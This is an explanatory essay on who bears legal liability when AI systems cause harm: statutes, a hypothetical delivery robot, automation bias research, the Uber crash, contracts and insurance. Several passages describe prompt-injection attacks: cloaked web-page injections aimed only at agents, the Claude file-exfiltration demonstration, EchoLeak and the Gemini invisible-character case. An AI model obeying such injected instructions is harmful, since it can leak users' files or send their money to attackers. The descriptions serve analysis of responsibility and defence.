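California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or point to another party's fault. The robot's developer, for example, could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the stickers.

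Congress has proposed more laws on this than it has passed. In response to the threat of cyberattacks by AI agents, senators from both parties called on 30 September 2026 for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Senator Josh Hawley had already questioned OpenAI about a July attack on the AI company Hugging Face that began with an OpenAI test, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

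An older bill, the AI LEAD Act, is closer to the robot's case. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people bring product liability claims under federal law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. That would remove doubts about whether models offered as online services count as products. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* says the bill would override state law only where the two conflict. The bill went to committee in September 2025, and ModernAction's *AI LEAD Act* lists no scheduled vote. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

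A Florida bill would have limited the liability of companies that make driving systems and restricted punitive damages against them. Electrek reports that the bill died in committee in March 2026, though its sponsor can introduce it again.

### Applying the law to the robot

If the developer sold the robot for use in an American city with snowy winters, the pedestrian's best claim in the snow version is for a design defect. The weather lockout is a practical alternative design, and an expert could explain how it would have prevented the accident. If the manual didn't mention snow, the pedestrian could also claim failure to warn.

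If the manual ruled out use in snow, most of the warning claim would fail, but the design claim might survive. Tesla's manual also restricted where drivers should use Autosteer, and the jury still held Tesla partly responsible. The courier firm would probably be negligent for ignoring the manual, and the developer would then argue that the firm, like McGee, should bear most of the loss.

In the sticker version, the pedestrian has to show that a careful developer would have expected altered signs and that a practical design would have kept the robot off the crossing. The developer's best defense would be evidence that it had planned for such attacks, tested against them and added a second check. If the stickers only advertised a band, the developer couldn't argue that a deliberate attack broke the chain of causation, and the case would look much more like the snow version.

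The amount the pedestrian collects could depend on the state. Only some states let a jury assign a share of the fault to a criminal who isn't in court. Suppose the loss is $50,000 and the jury puts 70% of the fault on the unknown attacker, 20% on the developer and 10% on the courier firm. The pedestrian gets $15,000 where each defendant pays only its own share, but can collect all $50,000 from either firm where joint and several liability applies in full.

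## How much responsibility can users fairly bear?

The driver in *Benavides* looked away from the road to find his phone, and the jury put two thirds of the responsibility on him. Many users do nothing so obviously careless. The delivery robot's attendant may be watching another robot when it enters the crossing, or may see the stickers and mistake them for ordinary vandalism.

### What users control and what they can't see

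Users often choose the task. A doctor who asks a chatbot to tidy up a letter takes a much smaller risk than one who asks it for a diagnosis. Users also decide how closely to watch a system and whether to act on its warnings. Someone who runs an agent at home decides which accounts it can reach. At work, the employer usually decides that, as well as how many robots one attendant has to watch.

A user rarely knows whether an input lies outside the training data. The attendant can see snow on the screen but can't know whether the training pictures included any unless the developer says so. The robot's behaviour may give no clue either, because a model can assign full confidence to a wrong interpretation of an unfamiliar scene.

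Hidden instructions are harder still to notice. Suppose a user sends an agent to compare hotels, and one hotel's page contains an injection. The user may not find it even by opening the page. As *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) points out, a malicious site could show the injection only to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else.

Software could warn users about attacks, but the warnings are often wrong. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested detectors on 38,675 pairs of web pages, built mainly from injections its researchers found on live websites. Even strong detectors flagged many harmless pages, and users who keep getting false alarms will probably start clicking past them. Models also sometimes followed injections they could correctly identify, so users can't assume that an agent will refuse to follow an attack it can recognise.

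### Automation complacency

People can also miss a problem in plain view when they monitor a system that nearly always works. Automation complacency is the drop in performance when someone doesn't monitor an automated system closely enough. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. A developer who makes a system more reliable may therefore make the person monitoring it less likely to catch the remaining failures.

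A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

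For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap averaged 14 percentage points across all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

Many doctors in the trial followed bad AI advice even though they had learned to evaluate AI output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped, but it does show that training wasn't enough. This is a problem for Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), obliges developers to enable human overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias.

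Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 people who each did six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. When they failed to fix one, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five 79% of the time. They readily noticed defects that a failed check pointed out.

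A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task immediately before it had a failed check, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that one visible failure won't keep an attendant alert for the rest of a shift.

Knowledge of the subject helped more than familiarity with AI. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, while people who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. These percentages are rough because there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which expertise gave limited protection. When radiologists saw wrong suggestions that they believed came from an AI, the share of mammograms they rated correctly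 fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced.

There is also evidence that such experiments overstate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that showed automation bias and four that didn't. Most of the nine used people with no stake in the result, or experts doing unfamiliar tasks. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that matched their real jobs. The doctors in Pakistan were doing familiar work, but their patients were fictional, so they might have been more careful with real ones.

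### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can protect the technology's reputation in a similar way, by taking the blame when the whole system fails, despite having had only limited control over it.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the reading they used instead was wrong. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began. Early newspaper headlines nonetheless blamed human error.

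Elish doesn't claim that the operators did nothing wrong, or that operators take the blame after every accident. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. She suggests this was partly because the public heard about the overdoses only after months of inquiry, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. A handful of cases can't show how common moral crumple zones are, and Elish writes mainly about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

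### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving. Rafaela Vasquez, the backup driver, was behind the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and after each switch it treated her as a new object and ignored her previous positions. It also could not predict that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk. Uber could easily have foreseen this gap. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its drivers occasionally met people crossing mid-block, and it trained those drivers to deal with jaywalkers.

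The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms and partly to let the driver take over. By then it was too late to prevent the crash, and the software wasn't designed to brake hard just to soften an impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests to avoid possible radar interference. Tests and simulations suggest that the Volvo's system would have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

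Vasquez was looking down until about a second before the impact. NTSB investigators found that she had spent nearly a third of the trip looking towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a video. Her lawyers said the video was playing on a different phone and she was looking at a work messaging program, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash.

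The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of drivers and its failure to deal with automation complacency as contributing causes. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car. The cars had cameras facing the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing causes.

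Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide but declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. "The defendant had one job and one job only," the prosecutor told the court. Vasquez's lawyer replied that Uber should share the blame, and that with only one employee in the car, such a crash was bound to happen.

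Elish discusses this crash as a likely moral crumple zone, but it only partly fits her definition. Vasquez had a clear view, a brake pedal and enough time, so she had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. It was reasonable to blame her, but less reasonable that she alone faced criminal charges, because Uber had designed a car that relied on one person to brake and then rarely checked whether that person was watching. Her guilt didn't reduce Uber's, because two parties can each be fully to blame for the same death.

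Uber later changed its software to account for jaywalkers. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told investigators the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The company also brought back the second employee and added a camera system that sends an alert when a driver looks away for several seconds. No driver could have made these changes, and they protect pedestrians better than punishing one driver does.

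### Where mock jurors put the blame

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, a study from November 2026, tested whether users tend to bear blame that jurors would rather place on the machine, which a single verdict such as *Benavides* can't show. In the study, 199 Americans acted as jurors. Each judged two of four invented accidents involving generative AI, which gave 398 records. The researchers registered their plan before collecting data.

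In the first phase, the jurors divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. In the second, the researchers told them that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide it among the other three. In the third, the jurors learned some of the legal rules that turn percentages of fault into money, saw the effect of their figures on a live calculator, and divided the fault again.

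Of the 190 jurors whose answers passed a comprehension check for both accidents, 69 (36%) put some fault on the AI in at least one of them. Altogether, the AI was blamed in 97 records. Whether that blame later moved to users and victims depends on what one thinks should have happened to it.

Suppose a juror first assigns 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. If the deployer ought to answer for its machine, its share should rise to 55% and the other two shouldn't change. By this standard, blame moved to the user, the victim or both in 71 of the 97 records, or 73%. But the juror might simply scale up the three remaining shares so that they add up to 100%, which gives about 12%, 47% and 41%. Counting only increases beyond that, blame moved in 26 of 95 records, or 27%. (Two records had put all the fault on the AI and left nothing to scale up.)

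The 27% is stronger evidence than the 73% that jurors became harsher on users or victims, because the 73% includes jurors who kept the people's shares in the same proportions. One juror who started with the figures above ended by assigning 25% of the fault to the victim, 30% to the deployer and 45% to the user. If the loss were $100,000 and the victim's compensation fell in proportion to the victim's fault, this change would reduce the compensation from $90,000 to $75,000.

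Learning the legal rules made little difference. Some rules have a threshold, such as one that denies all compensation to a victim who bears half the fault. Only 10 of 258 records crossed such a threshold after the jurors learned about it, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who hadn't.

The study has several limits. The jurors were paid online workers with university degrees, and they read short descriptions alone instead of hearing witnesses and arguing with one another. Every juror was told that the AI couldn't bear fault, so the study had no comparison group to show how many would have changed their figures without being told. The researchers wrote two of the four stories so that the deployer did nothing to cause the harm, which makes it less surprising that jurors placed some of the blame elsewhere. The stories also treated the developer and the deployer as one company, so the study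 can't show how jurors would divide fault between the robot's developer and the courier firm.

### The case for holding users responsible

If users never had to answer for accidents, some would take less care, as operators free of liability may do in the model by De Chiara and colleagues. Experiments offer some support for this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. It also notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability. The weaker bias among experts doing their usual work also suggests that people pay more attention when something depends on it.

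This argument is persuasive when the user can act on what they know. If the robot's screen shows "Snow: do not operate" and the attendant overrides the message to finish early, the attendant should bear responsibility. So should someone who tampers with a sensor or uses a system for a purpose its developer clearly ruled out. The developer may also be responsible, since under EU product liability law manufacturers are expected to allow for foreseeable misuse.

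But ignoring a warning isn't always careless. At Michigan, most alarms from the first version of Epic's sepsis model were false, so a nurse who dismissed one would usually have been right. The nurse should still look at the patient, because sepsis can kill. But a hospital that gives its nurses many false alarms and then blames a nurse for missing a real one is punishing a mistake it helped to cause.

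Helping users check a model's output may also be more efficient than threatening them with liability. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors saw ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's typical accuracy and a traffic light showing how far to trust each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other. Only the developer or deployer can add such a signal, so a user who misses an error is easier to excuse if neither of them added one.

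### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

The United Kingdom has chosen to protect some users by statute. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a "user-in-charge" is someone who sits in a position to control a vehicle but isn't controlling it while an authorised self-driving feature is on. With some exceptions, that person isn't criminally liable for how the vehicle drives. The section that defines the user-in-charge wasn't yet in force when the Act became law.

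The law firm SHMA says every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity". This entity, which might be the manufacturer, is responsible for the driving. A vehicle that can travel with nobody in charge on board must also have a licensed operator to oversee it. The Act is about road vehicles, so it may not cover a robot on the pavement, but the licensed operator is the closest equivalent to the courier firm. The duty to oversee the vehicle falls on an organisation, which can hire more attendants, rather than on the employee watching it.

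The protection depends on the vehicle passing a test. It must be able to travel autonomously in particular places and circumstances, and to do so "safely and legally", in the Act's words. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that the Act is meant to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that each authorisation must specify the places and circumstances. The operating conditions are therefore set in the authorisation rather than left to the manual.

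Users keep some duties. The Act has separate offences for dangerous use and tampering, and a user-in-charge can still be liable as a driver for matters other than how the vehicle drives. The immunity covers only criminal offences. Victims receive compensation mainly through insurers under a 2018 law, according to the law firm Shoosmiths.

The Act would not have protected Vasquez or the driver in *Benavides*, because no regulator had judged either car safe to drive without supervision. The Act therefore gives a clear rule for cars that can drive themselves, but not for the harder cases, in which a person supervises a system that isn't good enough to drive alone.

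### When user responsibility is fair

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* offers a test that is a useful start. Under this test, a person can be held responsible for what a system did only if the behaviour can be traced to them and they understood the system and could influence it. They also need time to act, so a user should answer for a failure only if they knew or should have known about the danger, had enough time to respond, and had real control over what happened next.

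In the snow version of the robot's accident, the attendant meets the first condition if they received the developer's warning and could see the snow. A warning in a manual that only the firm's manager has read isn't enough. In the sticker version, the attendant probably fails this condition, because the stickers look harmless.

Lack of time is often the greatest weakness of human oversight. Suppose an attendant watches ten robots in turn, for three seconds each, and a mistake becomes visible three seconds before it is too late to stop the robot. The attendant can catch the mistake only if it appears while they are watching that robot or in the three seconds before. That is 6 of every 30 seconds, so even an attendant who is never distracted and reacts instantly would catch just 20% of mistakes. Kretschmer and colleagues similarly object to the AI Act's reliance on human oversight, arguing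 that people react too slowly and bad outcomes are often too rare, so oversight is useful only against failures that follow a pattern. An attendant might not stop a robot in time to save a pedestrian, but could still notice that several robots had hesitated in the snow that morning and stop the fleet.

Real control takes more than a stop button. An attendant who expects to lose pay or their job for stopping deliveries has much less control than someone who can press the button freely. An office worker who has to approve hundreds of an agent's actions each day can't examine them all and will probably click "yes" out of habit. It would be fairer to ask for approval only for unusual and serious actions, such as paying a new recipient, and to show the worker where the request came from. A worker who then approved a payment to a stranger without reading the details could fairly bear some of the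 blame.

If one of the three conditions is missing, responsibility should go to whoever could have supplied it. The developer could have passed on the test results, and the courier firm could have given each attendant fewer robots to watch.

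## Can contracts and insurance move the responsibility?

A contract between the developer and the courier firm can't reduce what either owes the pedestrian, who never signed it, but it can change how much each firm ends up paying. In the earlier example, the courier firm paid the pedestrian €45,000 and could then seek €30,000 from the developer. If the purchase contract limits all such claims to one year's fees of €6,000, the courier firm recovers €6,000 and bears €39,000, although its share of the fault came to only €15,000.

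If the pedestrian sues the developer instead, a different clause could let the developer recover the whole bill from the courier firm, as long as the firm can pay.

### The usual terms

| Term | What it does | In the robot's case |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | The supplier declines to promise a result | The developer sells the robot "as is" and promises nothing about snow |
| Liability cap | Limits what one firm can recover from the other | The courier firm can recover at most one year's fees |
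| Indemnity | One firm agrees to pay claims that outsiders bring against the other | The developer pays if a stranger sues the courier firm over a misread sign |
| Permitted uses | The customer loses protection outside stated conditions | The courier firm may not run the robots in snow |
| Security duties | Each firm takes on particular precautions | The developer checks its suppliers' models, and the courier firm protects the attendants' passwords |
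| Duties to update and notify | A firm must repair or report known problems within a set time | The developer warns all ten courier firms when one reports a wrong crossing |

The provision in the last row gets less attention than caps and indemnities, but it probably prevents more accidents because it lets firms learn from one another's mistakes.

According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, businesses that deploy agents can ask suppliers to indemnify them for unauthorised autonomous conduct and malfunctions, while suppliers seek disclaimers and liability caps and are likely to demand a "human in the loop". Requiring human supervision can work as a hidden disclaimer. An attendant who watches ten robots in turn may catch only a fifth of their mistakes, but if the contract requires constant supervision, the developer can call each missed mistake a breach by the courier firm.

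Suppliers tend to win these negotiations. TermScout, a company that analyses contracts, reported in 2025 that 88% of AI suppliers capped their own liability and 33% offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims.

### What OpenAI, Splunk and Docker accept

Customers bear most of the responsibility for wrong outputs. In a 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI made business customers solely responsible for how they use outputs and for judging whether these are accurate and suitable. OpenAI's *Business terms* contain nearly the same clause. A fair reason for the clause is that OpenAI can't know, for example, that a courier firm will let an output decide where parcels go. But a firm that automates thousands of delivery notes a day can't check each output without giving up the automation.

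OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated in November, indemnify customers who build on its models against some claims from outsiders, including claims that an output infringes someone's intellectual property. This promise has exceptions, such as when the customer should have known about the infringement. It doesn't cover a pedestrian's claim for a broken wrist.

Liability caps can be very low. OpenAI's 2025 business agreement generally limited liability to the previous twelve months' fees. OpenAI's *Merchant feed terms of service*, which cover shops that supply product listings, limit the company's total liability to $1,000.

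OpenAI added new duties for users of autonomous agents on 30 September 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, a log of changes to companies' terms. Users must give an agent clear instructions, set limits and monitor it, and they are liable for the transactions it makes on their behalf.

Other software companies disclaim about as much or more. PromptArmor's *How vendors deflect liability for AI risk* reports that Splunk, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, disclaims the risks of its own AI agents except in cases of gross negligence, defects or misconduct. Docker, whose tools package and run software, disclaims damage from both its own AI features and other companies' AI, and requires customers to indemnify it. Splunk's exception for defects could matter a great deal, because Splunk may owe compensation if a successful prompt injection reveals a defect, but the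 customer bears the loss if the injection is an ordinary risk of using language models.

### JPMorgan and its customers' agents

Banks have written some of the plainest terms on AI agents. Section 8 of JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (version of 18 March 2026) covers customers who let an AI agent use their accounts. The bank treats the agent's instructions as the customer's own and has no duty to investigate whether the agent had authority to give them. The customer is responsible if the agent misinterprets an instruction, "performs unintended actions" or exceeds its authority, which is broad enough to cover prompt injection.

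The customer must also monitor the agent, because the bank won't automatically screen the agent's actions for "predictability, practicality or appropriateness". All scheduled transfers remain subject to the bank's internal review, which includes a fraud check.

JPMorgan has since tightened its position. *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) reports that the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced in October that it was blocking outside agents from customer accounts because of security risks. Colliander reports in *Bankerna* (2026) that revised terms of 27 October forbid third parties to log in with a customer's details and make customers who let an outside AI in anyway responsible for all the risks and losses.

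Wells Fargo adopted similar terms on 24 November, which require customers to keep proof that they have withdrawn an agent's permission. JPMorgan's March agreement already required customers to keep a record of their revocation and produce it on request, although Colliander relays a report in *American Banker* that Wells Fargo seemed to be the first bank to tie liability to such proof. Citi's customers bear the loss even if somebody hacks their AI tool, but Citi's new terms don't apply to the bank's own agents.

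The demand for proof makes sense in light of Regulation E, the American rule that limits consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers. A customer who reports a stolen card within two business days normally loses no more than $50. But if the customer gave someone access to the account, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank that the permission has ended. Colliander notes that no court or regulator has decided whether an AI agent counts as such a person. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, warns that the limit may not apply when agents are involved.

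The banks have a reasonable argument, since they didn't build or choose the agent, and customers can grant or withdraw its permissions outside the banks' systems. They also have a commercial motive, since an agent that moves savings to wherever interest is highest would make their cheap deposits more expensive.

The combined effect of the contracts is harder to defend. Suppose a customer's agent is comparing hotels, reads a page with hidden instructions, and sends $4,000 to a stranger. JPMorgan's terms make the customer liable for the payment, and if the agent is OpenAI's, so do OpenAI's terms. Yet the developer could make the model harder to hijack, and the bank could hold a first payment to an unknown recipient until the customer confirms it. The customer probably can't see the instructions, so they are rarely the least-cost avoider.

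Customers also cannot meet some of the conditions themselves. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* require agents to label all their traffic "deterministically" and to answer truthfully when asked whether they are human. PromptArmor considers some terms like these very difficult or impossible to follow. Only the agent's developer could build in the labels, and nobody can guarantee what a language model will answer.

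A platform that objects to an agent may be able to sue the agent's developer directly. In March 2026 a federal court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose agent logged in to shoppers' Amazon accounts with their permission. Frankfurt Kurnit explains that the court thought Amazon would probably win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because Amazon itself hadn't authorised the access. The case is now before an appeals court.

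The banks' terms apply only as far as the law permits. JPMorgan's agreement preserves any legal duty to act in good faith and with reasonable care. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is examining whether large banks are unfairly shifting agent losses to customers. Public rulings may be slow to come because JPMorgan's customers must take most disputes to individual arbitration unless they opt out within 60 days or use a small claims court.

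### Shared responsibility tables

Companies that rent out computing power publish tables showing which security tasks belong to them and which to the customer. Amazon's version distinguishes security "of" the cloud, such as locked data centres, from security "in" the cloud, such as customers' passwords. Microsoft publishes one for AI. A simplified table of this kind looks like this:

| Layer | Customer runs its own model on rented computers | Customer rents a model | Customer buys a finished assistant |
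|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and hardware | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier |
| Model | Customer | Supplier | Supplier |
| Application, including tools and filters | Customer | Customer | Supplier |
| Accounts, data and permissions | Customer | Customer | Customer |

These tables work well for tasks that one party can finish alone. The supplier can lock the data centre whether or not the customer has chosen good passwords.

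Prompt injection involves several rows at once. Suppose the courier firm rents the model that reads its delivery notes. A malicious note arrives in the firm's data, the supplier's model follows it, and the permissions the firm gave the model allow a parcel to be stolen. Each party can point to a row that belongs to the other. The supplier also can't fully do what its own row requires, because nobody yet knows how to make a model ignore every injected instruction.

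A more useful table would list duties for each step of an attack. The supplier would publish how often adaptive attackers succeed and provide a way to restrict the model's tools. The courier firm would use those restrictions and keep the notes and the record of actions. If an attack succeeded, the firms could argue about whether anyone had skipped a duty.

Suppliers have classified reports of prompt injection inconsistently. Microsoft treated EchoLeak, a 2025 weakness in its Copilot assistant, as a critical flaw in its own product and fixed it without asking customers to do anything. The same year, Google declined to act on a report that invisible characters could carry instructions to its Gemini assistant, because it regarded the method as social engineering, which means deceiving people.

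In October 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that injected instructions could make Claude send a user's files to an attacker's account. Anthropic first closed the report as outside the scope of its security programme, then accepted that such data theft was in scope. Its documentation had already described the risk and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly.

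Once a supplier admits a flaw, customers can expect a repair and a warning, and a lawyer can cite the admission as evidence of a defect. Calling the same problem a known risk instead leaves customers to protect themselves, sometimes by monitoring that few people can do well.

### Insurance when a model underperforms

An ordinary general liability policy pays when the insured firm is legally liable for injuring someone. It usually doesn't matter whether a careless employee or a vision model caused the injury, so the courier firm may already have cover for the snow accident even if its policy doesn't mention AI.

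Performance insurance pays when a model does worse than agreed, even if nobody is hurt. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has sold such cover since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla introduced a policy through insurers at Lloyd's of London. It could pay out if, for example, a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. A developer can use this cover to back a guarantee, so that the courier firm trusts even a small company to pay a refund.

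Whether distribution shift triggers a payment depends on the accuracy measure in the policy. The earlier model that misread every snowy crossing still had an overall accuracy of about 98.9%, so a policy that pays when overall accuracy falls below 98% would pay nothing. The courier firm would need a separate threshold for snow, and somebody would have to label enough snowy crossings to show that the robots' accuracy had fallen below it.

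To price such a policy, an insurer needs much the same evidence as an assurance case, such as test results from where the system is used, the history of its data and a plan for detecting drift. For AI agents, insurers also want evidence of how the agents perform under attack. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded in 2025, links cover to its AIUC-1 standard, which calls for repeated adversarial testing. This gives developers a financial reason to test before an accident. But the results will be misleading if the insurer accepts tests against a fixed list of old attacks, because they don't show how the system handles new ones.

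### Exclusions and the gaps they leave

Other insurers have instead moved to exclude AI-related claims. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One removes general liability cover for bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion in 2025 for policies such as directors' and professional liability. It applies to any actual or alleged use of AI.

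Verisk's wording applies to systems that create content or responses. That clearly includes the model that reads delivery notes, but probably not a vision model that only labels pictures. A robot steered by a model that handles both images and text could be a costly borderline case.

An attack can also go uncovered even when the firm has several policies. Cyber insurance typically covers break-ins and stolen data but excludes bodily injury, and the person with the stickers didn't break into anything. If the courier firm's general liability policy also excludes AI, it may not be covered under either policy. Crime policies that cover losses from tricking an employee may not cover losses from tricking a language model. The firm should ask about these cases in writing before it buys the robots.

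### Why correlated failures are hard to insure

Insurance works because few customers have losses in the same year. Suppose 1,000 courier firms each have a 1% chance of losing €100,000 in a year. The insurer expects to pay €1 million a year. If the losses are independent, a reserve of €2 million falls short only about once in 600 years. If all the firms use one model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer still pays an average of €1 million a year, but it pays nothing in most years and owes €100 million about once a century.

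Real cases lie between these extremes. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of one firm's loss, here about €9,950, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two firms' losses. The standard deviation of the total for $n$ firms is

$$\sigma\sqrt{n + n(n-1)\rho}$$

With no correlation this is about €315,000. A correlation of only 0.05 raises it to about €2.2 million. Signing up more firms doesn't solve the problem, because the second term under the root grows with the square of $n$.

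An insurer can spread the risk of snow by covering robot fleets in different climates, since snow rarely falls on every city at once. The risk of a bad update or a backdoor is harder to spread because it reaches every city where robots use the model. Covering fleets that use different suppliers' models helps only partly, since attacks designed on one model often work on others. The insurer also may not know which of its customers share a model, because they bought it inside different products.

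Ordinary software has already caused a loss of this kind. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, which models such risks, estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover 10% to 20%. Delta Air Lines estimated its loss at about $500 million, and CrowdStrike replied that its contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. In 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue a claim for gross negligence, and such a claim may let a customer recover more than the cap.

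Insurers can limit what they pay for any one event, ask customers which models they use, or buy reinsurance. A limit per event protects the insurer by leaving losses above the limit with the customers, who all need the money at the same time.

### Strangers, void clauses and small firms

Contracts between businesses don't bind consumers or regulators, as Frankfurt Kurnit points out, and courts may look closely at a disclaimer from a company that designed or controlled the AI agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court let job applicants pursue discrimination claims directly against the supplier of a screening tool, on the theory that the supplier had acted as the employers' agent. A Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

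Some exclusions of liability are void no matter who signs them. In the United Kingdom, a business can't use a contract term or notice to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. The EU's new product liability rules have a similar effect for injured victims, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes.

A small courier firm gets little of this protection. It usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms, and as a business it often can't rely on consumer law. It can still choose a developer with published test results, insist on being told about known failures, and ask to see the developer's insurance certificate. A developer is more likely to agree to these requests than to remove a liability cap for a small customer, because they cost it less.

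The pedestrian will be compensated only if somebody can pay, and legislators can address that directly by requiring insurance. Florida, for example, requires operators of delivery robots on pavements to carry at least $100,000 of liability cover. That would pay for one broken wrist, but the minimum applies to an operator's whole fleet, so the cover could run out if snow caused several robots to injure people on the same morning.
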